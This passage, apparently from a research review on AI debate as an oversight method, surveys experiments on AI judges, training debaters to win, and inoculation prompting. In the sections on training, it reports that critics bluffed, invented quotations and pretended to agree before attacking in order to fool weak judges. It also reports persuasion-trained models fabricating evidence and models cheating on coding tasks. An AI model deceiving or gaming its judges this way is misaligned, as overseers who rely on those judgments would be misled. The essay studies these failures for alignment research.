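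Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge treats the critic's position as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was hardly better than the judge. The judge also checked the answers much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony. Since both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

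### What an advocate can offer instead of its word

Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the proposer, so its disagreement was itself evidence that the answer was wrong. A critic assigned to argue against the proposer disagrees whether or not the answer is right, so the judge learns nothing about the answer from the disagreement itself.

Suppose half of the proposer's answers are correct, and a critic that can choose its side is right about 85% of all the answers. A judge who copies the critic's verdict will also be right 85% of the time. If the critic is instead assigned to argue that every answer is wrong, the same judge will be right only 50% of the time.

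The judge can recover much of the loss by checking the objections. Suppose the assigned critic finds a real flaw that the judge can confirm in 72% of the wrong answers, and raises a false objection that survives the judge's check in 10% of the correct ones. If the judge rejects an answer only when an objection survives, it is right 81% of the time. A poorer judge, who accepts false objections to 40% of the correct answers, is right 66% of the time. An assigned critic can therefore be nearly as useful as a free one, but only to a judge who checks the objections. A rule against inventing flaws would help the poorer judge most.

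An advocate's argument is *usable* if the judge can check it without trusting the advocate and the result should affect the verdict. For example, "His letter calls the ship sound" is usable when a program has verified the quotation, but a judge who cannot see the log cannot use "Nothing in the log suggests that he knew". A usable argument can still favour the wrong side, as the letter does, so a judge needs to hear from both debaters.

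An experiment by Khan and colleagues supports this definition. They compared debates in which the debaters could only quote the story, only argue in their own words, or do both. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately from quotations alone and least accurately from arguments alone. Adding free argument to the quotations helped the debater with the wrong answer more than the debater with the right one. Allowing only quotations would be too restrictive for many questions, since somebody has to explain why the letter matters, but the judge should trust the explanation less than the document.

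Judges do not reliably make that distinction. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes believed quotations that the program had marked as unverified, despite their instructions. They also favoured longer arguments, even when these were worse.

A speaker can also sway people without giving reasons. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, some participants saw only a line saying which answer the assistant considered correct. When participants weren't told whether earlier advice had been right, this line moved their confidence about 20 points towards the assistant's answer, on a scale where 100 points separates certainty in one answer from certainty in the other. Full conversations moved people further. Without this feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was still at least as persuasive as one that had always been right.

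The participants knew that the advisor might be mistaken, but not that it had been told what to argue. Telling them clearly that it had been assigned a side might have made them more careful. The experiments didn't test that, but they suggest that people can seldom tell from the arguments alone that an advocate is unreliable.

### Human judges and weaker AI judges

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges in debates with assigned sides. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten topics, including supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Debate made the human judges more accurate, but most of the AI judges showed no comparable gain.

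Among AI judges without an assigned outlook, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this could be chance. Skilled advocacy on both sides lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

These figures do not show that people are better judges. After reading a debate, people still scored only about eight points above guessing, far below what most of the larger models had scored before reading one. Carro and colleagues think the models had less to learn because they already knew many of the facts from training. They also suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large, but they did not vary that gap directly.

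The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about a topic. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when its assigned belief was false and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was true. A single consultant instead improved the accuracy of judges with false beliefs and reduced that of judges with true ones. This may be because two advocates gave each judge an argument for what it already thought, which a single consultant often wouldn't. However, the judges may have been partly obeying the prompt, which told them to answer from their assigned outlook.

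An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), was more favourable to AI judges. GPT-4o argued assigned sides of claims about COVID-19, citing reference sources it had been given. Human accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. AI judges reached 69.8% after debate, and 78.5% when the researchers gave them the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people. AI judges therefore do not always perform worse.

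The consultancy results also show how often an unopposed advocate can mislead a judge. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded judges who had started with the right one about half the time, while consultants arguing for the right answer persuaded judges who had started with the wrong one about three-quarters of the time. Judges could therefore tell a good case from a bad one to some extent. But Rahman and colleagues found that an opponent protected correct answers much better, at least among judges with mainstream views about COVID-19, who went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

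An advocate is more useful to the judge in the captain debate than to a judge who already knows the facts. This judge has seen neither the log nor the letter, so a verified quotation from either debater gives it new information, whatever the debater believes. The advocate for "no" is useful if it finds the letter and explains why a captain who knew about the damage might not have written it.

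## Does honesty in role survive training to win?

A prompt can tell the captain's advocate to quote only real documents and to concede when it has no case. Training then rewards the advocate for winning, and it may lose more often if it follows those instructions. Kenton and colleagues' experiment gives the fullest account of how such training affects a critic. In other experiments, trained debaters behaved noticeably worse or better, and differences between the set-ups suggest why.

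### One model in both roles

Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The same model played proposer and critic under different prompts. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout training and could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training began slightly below that level and quickly passed it, so the judge was soon judging solutions it could not reliably have produced itself.

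For each problem, the training program picked one turn at random, either the solution or the critique, and generated several versions of it. It then completed a debate from each version and had the judge vote, to see which versions won more votes. Both debaters could reason in private before writing. The judge cast eight votes on each debate. The proposer's reward was its share of those votes, r, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. The program used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

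| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge. The two-point gain is less certain than it looks because it pools only three runs without an opponent and four with one. The comparison with true answers rests on a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent.

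The larger benefit came after the peak. To track the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong answers. An MCC of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is then 0.58. If it later accepts 74 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.34. But the proposer's average reward rises, because the judge now accepts 94 answers instead of 80.

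This is roughly what happened without an opponent, as reward rose while the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the MCC held for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training instead of falling. A developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than you would judge from the two points alone.

The judge's written evaluations also changed, although its weights did not. When the proposer had no opponent, the evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. In one example from late in training, the proposer gave a wrong answer to a counting problem and added remarks written as if by an opponent who could find no flaws, and the judge accepted the answer. When there was a real critic, the judge kept checking solutions step by step.

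### How the critic changed

The critic never gets a higher reward for conceding than for attacking. If the solution is correct, an honest "I found no flaw" gets a reward close to zero, while a bluff that sways one of the eight votes gets 0.125. If the solution is wrong, attacking it gets an even higher reward. As the proposer improves, the critic argues the false side more often. When the proposer is about 75% accurate, about three in four critiques attack a correct answer.

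These incentives would explain why even the critics asked to be honest brokers had almost stopped conceding by the end of training. Some of what replaced the concessions was honest. Kenton and colleagues describe two main strategies. In one, the critic pointed to steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, and the judge found this convincing. In the other, the critic quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. This sometimes won a vote or two but seldom a majority.

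Two critiques from the second half of training show how similar a sound objection and a bluff can look. In the first, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression and assumed that a quantity could reach the end of its range. The critic correctly replied that at this point an equation that needed three positive roots had only one real root, and the judge ruled for the critic. In the second, the proposer had correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence. The critic accused it of contradicting itself over a case it had handled properly, and the judge rejected the objection. Both times the critic claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase taken from the prompt, so the judge could learn nothing from the critic's confidence and had to do the algebra.

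Kenton and colleagues call the second critique a bluff, but they do not print the critic's private reasoning, so it may have been an honest mistake. A further experiment suggests that ignorance is not the whole explanation. They froze the proposer and rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. They then rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, which ordinary debate training does not do. The critic improved only slowly, even with true answers to train on. They suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade.

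Private reasoning should help an honest critic, who can use it to discard mistaken objections before anyone reads them. Arcadia Alignment turned this reasoning off to save money, and its critics often raised and withdrew several mistaken objections before finding a real flaw. By then the judge distrusted them, even though withdrawing a mistaken objection is honest.

The clearest evidence about what keeps a critic honest comes from the runs with a weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. Against this judge, the critic began inventing quotations and bluffing in other ways, and nearly all its valid objections were to copying errors. The reward rule and starting model were unchanged, so weakening the judge was enough to produce the fabrication. The researchers describe the transcripts but don't give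 a rate, so it is unclear how common the fabrication became.

When the proposer could reply to the critique, the weakened judge paid attention to the mathematics again and was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been without a rebuttal. The debaters did not become more civil, however. The proposer started using capitals and accusations too, and Kenton and colleagues concede that neither side learned the behaviour they had hoped for.

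In one critique from these runs, the critic asked the judge to examine the proposer's calculation of a derivative, which it called crucial to the argument. The derivative hardly mattered, because the proposer had found its answer by separate algebra and checked it directly. Directing a judge to the weakest step is useful, but this critic directed it to an irrelevant step, which a judge limited to fifty words has no room to examine.

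### What the word limits cost

Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. The solution had no limit. The researchers added the limits because the critic had won almost every preliminary debate without them. Kenton and colleagues report in their post about the work that accuracy had collapsed too. They think the critic has an advantage partly because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack.

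All three word limits gave similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues now think debate training results in a hacked judge by default, unless something restrains the players.

They acknowledge that the limits may leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error. The critic in the problem about the smallest value had room to state that the equation had one real root, but not to prove it. The judge confirmed the claim only after a very long calculation of its own. A weaker judge would have had to accept the claim without checking it or ignore it.

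A word limit also restricts honest critics more than dishonest ones. A critic can falsely claim "the proposer misread the problem" in five words, but may need two hundred to show that a proof fails. The limit keeps a critic from overwhelming the judge with text, but it doesn't prevent short lies. A tight limit would leave the captain's advocate no room to explain why a mate might have written the repair request, but enough to claim falsely that "the log never mentions repairs".

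### Proposers told to answer wrongly

Reward can also push a debater towards the truth. Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to give a wrong final answer, hide a subtle mistake in the reasoning and deceive the judge. At first the proposers obeyed, often clumsily. Some jumped to answers that their own working didn't support, and one wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. As training went on, they stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as proposers given the normal prompt.

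This happened with and without a critic. The researchers hypothesize that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a planted error. They describe the test as fairly mild, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

Some critics also had instructions to mislead, and training did not stop them from doing so. With the weakened judge, they invented arithmetic errors and bluffed frequently, and the judge often believed them. The proposer's accuracy still rose about as much as usual.

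The difference arises because only the proposer can change the answer. A proposer told to lie can earn more reward by switching to the correct answer, but a critic facing a correct answer is rewarded only if the judge rejects it. The misleading prompt also instructs the critic to get correct answers rejected, so training gave it no incentive to stop misleading the judge about them. The prompt and the reward conflict only when the solution is wrong. The captain's advocate is in the critic's position because it is assigned "no" and rewarded for "no".

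In these experiments, training overrode both an instruction to be honest and an instruction to deceive, each time because other behavior earned more reward. A reference model whose honesty comes only from its prompt may stay honest, since nobody trains it, but the model in training needs the penalty as well as the prompt.

### A critic that agrees before it attacks

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which accuracy also rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. The debaters there were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the short format, the proposer gave a solution and the critic replied. In the long format, the proposer then answered the critique and the critic had a final turn.

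With the small judge, debate improved the proposer more than training on the judge's verdict alone, but less than training on true answers. In the long format, the judge's agreement with the true answers dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because it had begun rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, typically calling it an incomplete proof.

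In the long format, the critic also learned to feign agreement. It told the judge in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then said in its last turn that it was wrong. This probably worked because the proposer's only reply came in between, when there was nothing to rebut. A critic that does this routinely is not changing its mind, so one of its two statements is insincere. The critic did this even though the debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth.

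The proposer probably kept improving while the judge rejected good work because training compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones after hearing a fair critic, but only 30% and 10% after hearing a harsh one. If half the attempts are correct, a correct one scores 0.25 above the average with the fair critic and 0.10 above it with the harsh critic. The signal is weaker but still favors correct solutions. It would vanish if the critic got the judge to reject correct and wrong solutions at the same rate.

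The researchers blame two features of the game. The critic always gains from a rejection and never from being honest, and it speaks last. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements simultaneously so that neither can hold back an attack until it is too late to answer. They don't know whether these changes would make the format robust or just move the problem elsewhere.

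Simultaneous statements would deal with the ambush but not the one-sided reward. The penalty addresses the reward, but how well it works depends on how accurately the judge identifies spurious critiques. Suppose a bluff gains the critic 0.3 on average and the proposer can expose one bluff in five. The penalty must exceed 1.5 to make bluffing unprofitable. If the same procedure wrongly labels one valid critique in ten as spurious, a penalty of 1.5 takes an average of 0.15 from an honest critic each time it speaks. If the proposer can expose only one bluff in twenty, the penalty must exceed 6, and an honest critic loses at least 0.6 on average per critique, so it may do best to say nothing.

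The results come from one random seed on one set of problems. The researchers also worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic, and they lacked some useful controls. They present the run as an illustration. The critic's conduct is still persuasive evidence because it appeared with both judges they tried, although the decline was slower and milder when the judge was another copy of Qwen3-30B.

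Kenton and colleagues think the other team's starting model had already nearly mastered its problems, which led that team to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. Critique length may also matter. The other team's critics could write up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, and their behaviour resembles what Kenton and colleagues saw before imposing limits.

### Debaters that learned to quote

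The older experiment in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had a more encouraging result. Its debaters argued assigned sides of questions about a story that the judge could not read, and a program verified their quotations. Training raised their average win rate against other versions of the model from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was also about 4 percentage points more accurate after debates between models fully trained to win than after debates between versions trained only to imitate debate transcripts.

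Fully trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start of training. Consultants, trained to persuade the same judge unopposed, quoted 70% fewer, although this drop was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of what a consultant quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. The judge did not become more accurate as the consultants improved.

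Arnesen and colleagues infer that an opponent's presence during training discourages baseless claims, which look worse beside well-evidenced ones. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment did not isolate it, because debaters and consultants trained under somewhat different settings. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite effect in a related test. When they showed their judge two solutions side by side and rewarded the preferred one, the model hacked the judge faster than when it submitted one solution at a time. Comparison alone evidently isn't enough to discourage such tactics, and in the story debates the judge was comparing evidence that a program had checked.

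Refutation contributed little to the improvement. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. Debates of one turn, which left no room for a reply, were as useful as debates of two. With a single consultant the judge was right 68% of the time, and debate's advantage over this came mostly from having a case for each side.

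Arnesen and colleagues also tested their debaters on GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained against. Win rates for different versions of the debater had a correlation of 0.98 between the two judges, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The researchers take this as a sign that the debaters learned generally useful ways of arguing. The result rules out tricks that work on only one judge, but both judges were OpenAI models and may have shared weaknesses.

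Debaters that quote more are not necessarily more honest. In a sample debate between fully trained models, the question was why a family was travelling through space. One debater wrote that the story explicitly described a missionary effort to colonise planets, and quoted a character who looks forward to having many babies. The other wrote that the story explicitly gave money as the motive, and quoted a grandfather complaining that his relatives were waiting to inherit his fortune. Both quotations were real, but neither contained the explicit statement the debater claimed. The debaters obeyed the ban on invented evidence, which a program enforced, but broke the rule against false statements of fact, which nobody enforced.

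Training on assigned sides doesn't always produce more quotation, either. In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 on similar questions, also with verified quotations and no cap on how much a debater could quote. The amount they quoted stayed roughly constant. The debaters became more convincing, and a reading of about 30 debates suggested that they chose better evidence, but there was no strong link between their skill and the judge's accuracy. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but the judge was being trained at the same time. A model that already quotes well may gain little from quoting more, and the small model in the other experiment may have had more to learn.

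### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment | Arnesen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides | The critic always wants a rejection | The critic always wants a rejection | Each debater argues both sides equally often |
| Last word | Critic, or proposer if there is a rebuttal | Critic | Nobody, since speeches are simultaneous |
| Checked by a program | Nothing in the arguments | Nothing in the arguments | Quotations |
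| Judge | Weaker than the debaters | Much weaker, or equal | A stronger model that has not read the story |
| Reference model | None reported | None reported | A model trained on debate transcripts |

The strength of the judge has the best evidence, because two of the experiments varied it while keeping the debate format the same. Critics fabricated more when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, and the Qwen critic took longer to mislead a judge as capable as itself. Arnesen and colleagues used a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo to judge debaters with only 8 billion parameters. That judge lacked access to the story, which verified quotations can provide, but a judge that can't follow a proof has no similar remedy.

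Symmetry probably matters too. When either debater may be on the true side, both learn the same tricks, and the effects on the judge tend to cancel out. A critic's tricks all push the judge towards rejection, which would explain why the Qwen judge's errors were mostly rejections of correct work. The critic also defends falsehoods more often. Late in Kenton and colleagues' training, about three-quarters of the critic's sides were false, compared with half of all sides in the story debates.

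Speaking last gives a debater an advantage, but it can't decide the outcome by itself. Carro and colleagues had their debaters speak simultaneously because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. Yet the critic spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main runs, and their judge still performed well. When Arcadia Alignment let the proposer reply, accuracy rose on programming problems and visual puzzles but fell on formal proofs.

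The reference model is the hardest factor to assess. The experiment with the best-behaved debaters was the only one known to have used a KL penalty, but it also had a stronger judge, verified quotations, symmetric roles and probably much less training pressure. Its reference model was trained on transcripts that nobody had selected for honesty, so the penalty at most preserved the ordinary habits of people and models trying to win.

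The researchers in these experiments did not report how often debaters made false statements about the evidence, before or after training. They counted verdicts and quoted words, and otherwise described what they read in the transcripts. Testing whether an honest reference helps would require training the same critic against the same weak judge twice, once with a penalty for departing from a careful advocate and once without, and counting the fabrications in each run.

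## Does advocacy training change what a model says sincerely?

Samuel Johnson thought that a lawyer left his courtroom manner in court. Whether the same is true of a language model is easy to test in principle. A researcher can ask the model whether the captain knew about the damage, train it on thousands of speeches for assigned sides, and then ask again in a new conversation with no side assigned. Both answers are sincere assertions, meaning that the model presents them as what it takes to be true. The second should match the first unless the model learned something relevant between the two conversations.

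No published experiment seems to have tested whether training a model to debate changes what it says sincerely. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy in mathematics and the reliability of the judge, and left any effect on deception to future work. One of their results is mildly reassuring, because the same model that learned to attack correct solutions also continued to produce them. But training rewarded correct solutions directly, so the result tells us little about answers that training doesn't reward, such as an admission that the model skipped a step. The remaining evidence is indirect and mixed.

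### A prosecutor trained to convict

In the nearest experiment, the models always argued the same side. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as the prosecutor in trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. After each turn, the juror reported its probability of conviction. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Nobody argued for the defence, so this was a form of consultancy.

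After 100 training steps on 1,121 cases, the prosecutors were much more persuasive and much less honest. When a juror began with a 10% probability of conviction, the 4-billion-parameter model raised it by 0.49 on average before training and by 0.86 afterwards. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also invented more when persuading a buyer to view a house and when giving nutrition advice, two tasks they had never trained on.

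Wei and colleagues then collected 100 of the models' fabricated claims from each of three stages of training (the start, the middle and the end). They asked the model at every stage whether each claim was a true, accurate fact about the case. In one version, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it saw the trial up to just before the fabrication, when the judge interrupted with a question that the model was "required to answer truthfully for the court record".

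As training went on, the model accepted more of the same false claims as true. It also made more of these mistakes when the question interrupted the trial than when it was asked separately. If the captain's advocate changed in the same way, it might tell an ordinary user, as well as the judge, that the log records finished repairs. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was not deliberate deception, because the model could not recognise its own inventions.

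This is the most worrying result for Johnson's prediction, but the test leaves other explanations open. Every claim in it was false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would have produced the same figures. Mixing in real items from the evidence list would have tested for this. Wei and colleagues also didn't compare the prosecutors with models trained for 100 steps on something unrelated to persuasion, which might also have made small models worse at checking a list.

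The researchers also tried to repair the problem. They trained some prosecutors to recognise fabrications mid-trial. These prosecutors reached near-perfect accuracy but used almost as many forbidden tactics as before. The eleven forbidden tactics included false information, misrepresentation and impersonating an authority. Other prosecutors lost reward for each forbidden tactic they used. By the end of training they used less than half as many, but they had not become significantly better at recognising fabrications.

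A model can therefore learn to answer truthfully about the evidence and still invent evidence when it argues. It can also learn to invent less evidence without answering more truthfully. Honesty in role requires both truthful answers and arguments free of invented evidence, and a developer who measures only one cannot assume the other.

### Narrow habits that spread

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside the task it was trained on. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to write insecure code, without warning, for users who had asked for ordinary programming help. The models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, notes that the effects were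 strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model specialised for coding.

Some of this damage affected what the models said sincerely. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with emergent misalignment had scored 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, lower than the original model. The training data contained no false answers to general questions, so the models had picked up dishonesty from examples of a different kind of misconduct.

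The insecure-code model harmed a user who trusted it, whereas the captain's advocate follows its instructions before a judge who knows about them. Betley and colleagues included a control that is closer to advocacy. They trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Those models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests.

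MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning could produce a similar spread. Their models at Anthropic learned to cheat on coding tasks and also misbehaved in other ways. After further training on human feedback, one model was still misaligned, but only in some contexts. This result is more relevant to judge hacking, such as forging a log entry, than to advocacy itself.

Two other studies trained or tested models for persuasion itself. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) fine-tuned two small models that wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Simulated audience members with 20 different personalities chose between two messages on the same subject, and each model trained on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of the messages. A program based on GPT-4o then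 looked for misconduct.

The headline result, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, reflects one model's rise from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The other model's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. That was the only decrease in ten comparisons, which covered five kinds of misconduct in two models, and most of the increases were small. Disinformation in election statements, for example, rose from about 5% or 6% to between 6% and 7%. The models had instructions to stay truthful. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from the 78 in the news article to 80, which would hardly persuade anyone on its own and looks more like carelessness about facts than a strategy.

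*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, covers 91,000 persuasive conversations with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, in which models made more than 466,000 checkable claims. The claims averaged 77 out of 100 for accuracy, and raters judged 19% of them to be mostly inaccurate. The most persuasive models and prompts tended to be the least accurate, and training methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. More persuasive models included more information in a conversation, which gave them more opportunities to make inaccurate claims.

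The tasks in these two studies resemble assigned advocacy more than writing insecure code does, but both studies checked only what models said while persuading. A model could exaggerate in every campaign speech and still describe the candidate accurately to someone who asked. Neither study gave the persuader an opponent who could expose a false claim during the exchange.

A loss of accuracy is not inevitable either. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) made debate prompts compete before a judge, discarded the less successful half of each generation and had a model write new variants of the rest. It concludes that selecting for persuasion produced strategies that generalized better to new material than selecting for truth did. Because the experiment changed only the prompts, not the model's weights, it could not have damaged the answers the model gives without those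 prompts.

### How an instruction can contain a habit

The teaching control in Betley and colleagues' work suggests that asking for bad behaviour during training can keep it from spreading. In 2025, two groups turned this into a method they agreed to call *inoculation prompting*. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Once the developer removes the instruction after training, the behaviour largely disappears.

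In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics problems, written entirely in capital letters. A model trained on this data without an added prompt learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English but often still used capitals. The method also worked on emergent misalignment. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts, models learned to write insecure code but seldom became broadly misaligned.

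Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising. If a prompt already makes a Spanish answer likely, the model needs little adjustment to match one, so training is less likely to change how it responds to other prompts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose training ends with a behaviour in 95% of responses. If the behaviour began at 1%, its odds have to rise from 1:99 to 19:1, a factor of nearly 1,900. If the prompt already produces it 90% of the time, the odds only have to roughly double.

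Several results fit this account. Prompts that described the behaviour worked, while a similar prompt that left it out did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and the prompt "You are Bob" then protected against Spanish. The same method gave weaker protection with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, compared many instructions in four settings. In general, the better an instruction elicited the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it protected against that behaviour afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In one setting, they trained a Qwen model on about 24,000 Reddit replies that were both persuasive and abusive. Models trained with a request for "a very mean and disrespectful response" and tested without it were less abusive than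 models trained on the same replies with an ordinary prompt and tested with a safety instruction. The first group was also slightly more persuasive, perhaps because the judge preferred politeness.

### Does an assigned side work as an inoculation?

The instruction "Argue that the captain did not know" probably works as an inoculation for a model that readily argues assigned sides. The instruction accounts for the speeches in favour of "no", so training on them should give the model little reason to answer "no" when a user asks whether the captain knew. A reluctant model would get less protection, because the instruction has to elicit the behaviour to protect against it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that requests for harmful conduct often failed to elicit it, possibly because the models refused. "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" elicited more harmful conduct, which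 is mildly encouraging for instructions that assign a role.

The instruction assigns a side but doesn't ask for forgery. Suppose a willing advocate argues "no" in 90% of its attempts and forges evidence in 1%, and training makes both almost universal. The instruction explains the first change but hardly any of the second. Training the model to forge evidence then resembles training it to write insecure code for a user who didn't ask for it, which is the kind of training that changes a model's behavior on other tasks.

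A developer could extend the protection by adding "you may invent evidence" to the prompt. That might keep forgery out of ordinary conversations, but it would give up honesty in role and expose the judge to more forgeries. An honest advocate needs a strict prompt, such as "quote only real documents", but if training rewards forgery under that prompt, the forgery could be more likely to spread to ordinary conversations. The model would be rewarded for disobeying as well as lying, and the prompt would contain no permission to explain the forgery. Stricter rules against forgery therefore make it more important that training never rewards it.

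The wording of an instruction also matters, sometimes in ways that are hard to predict. In one of Wichers and colleagues' settings, a small model that learned to praise users for correct solutions also began agreeing with wrong ones. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against this, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did much worse. Instructions to *say* that the user was correct also performed poorly. Debate prompts usually tell a model what to say, so if the pattern holds for larger models, an instruction to argue for "no" could protect less than one to reason as though "no" were true. Reasoning that way is close to what Cohen called acceptance.

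Both papers studied imitation of fixed examples, whereas debaters usually learn from their own speeches. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues' inoculation prompts substantially reduced emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning, so the method can work outside imitation. But Wichers and colleagues found signs that the protection weakens over longer training, perhaps because the model gradually comes to interpret the instruction differently. This could affect debaters, since their training can be long.

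### Where inoculation fails

Dubiński and colleagues showed that inoculated models can still produce the unwanted behaviour in some contexts. When they repeated the teaching control with GPT-4.1, the model appeared well behaved on ordinary questions. When they put the same questions inside a prompt about preparing class materials, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

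In their experiment closest to assigned advocacy, they instructed the model to lie. They used a system prompt with instructions to give obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions and to handle "every other input truthfully and helpfully", and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers under that prompt. They then asked it open questions that were not trivia, which it should have answered honestly under the prompt. With the training prompt still in place, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them.

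The self-written condition is more like debate training, where a model learns from its own speeches. In it, GPT-4.1 showed no misalignment when the prompt asked for "obvious answers" or "right answers" to trivia questions. In a related experiment, self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including the model's reasoning in the training examples reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

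This suggests that the captain's advocate may answer truthfully when a user asks in a new conversation, but may not when a judge interrupts the debate, because the judge's question comes under the same prompt used in training. An instruction to answer truthfully outside the role may not fix this, since GPT-4.1's prompt already contained such an instruction.

Later work has found the same weakness in other versions of the method:

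| Study | Result |
|---|---|
| *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) | A model trained with an invented "quarantine" word scored 0.21 for misalignment by default and 0.51 when the prompt contained a related cue |
| *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) | Unwanted traits leaked under unrelated prompts, and leaked most in harmful-advice tests when the prompt had the same structure as the training prompt; a "stratified" variant leaked less in all 36 comparisons |
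| *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) | A prompt brought the behaviour back more strongly if it put the model in an internal state like the one it had during training; similar wording was a poorer guide |
| *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) | A variant with a learned label worked on programming cheats but failed on the Reddit replies and on agreement with wrong answers |

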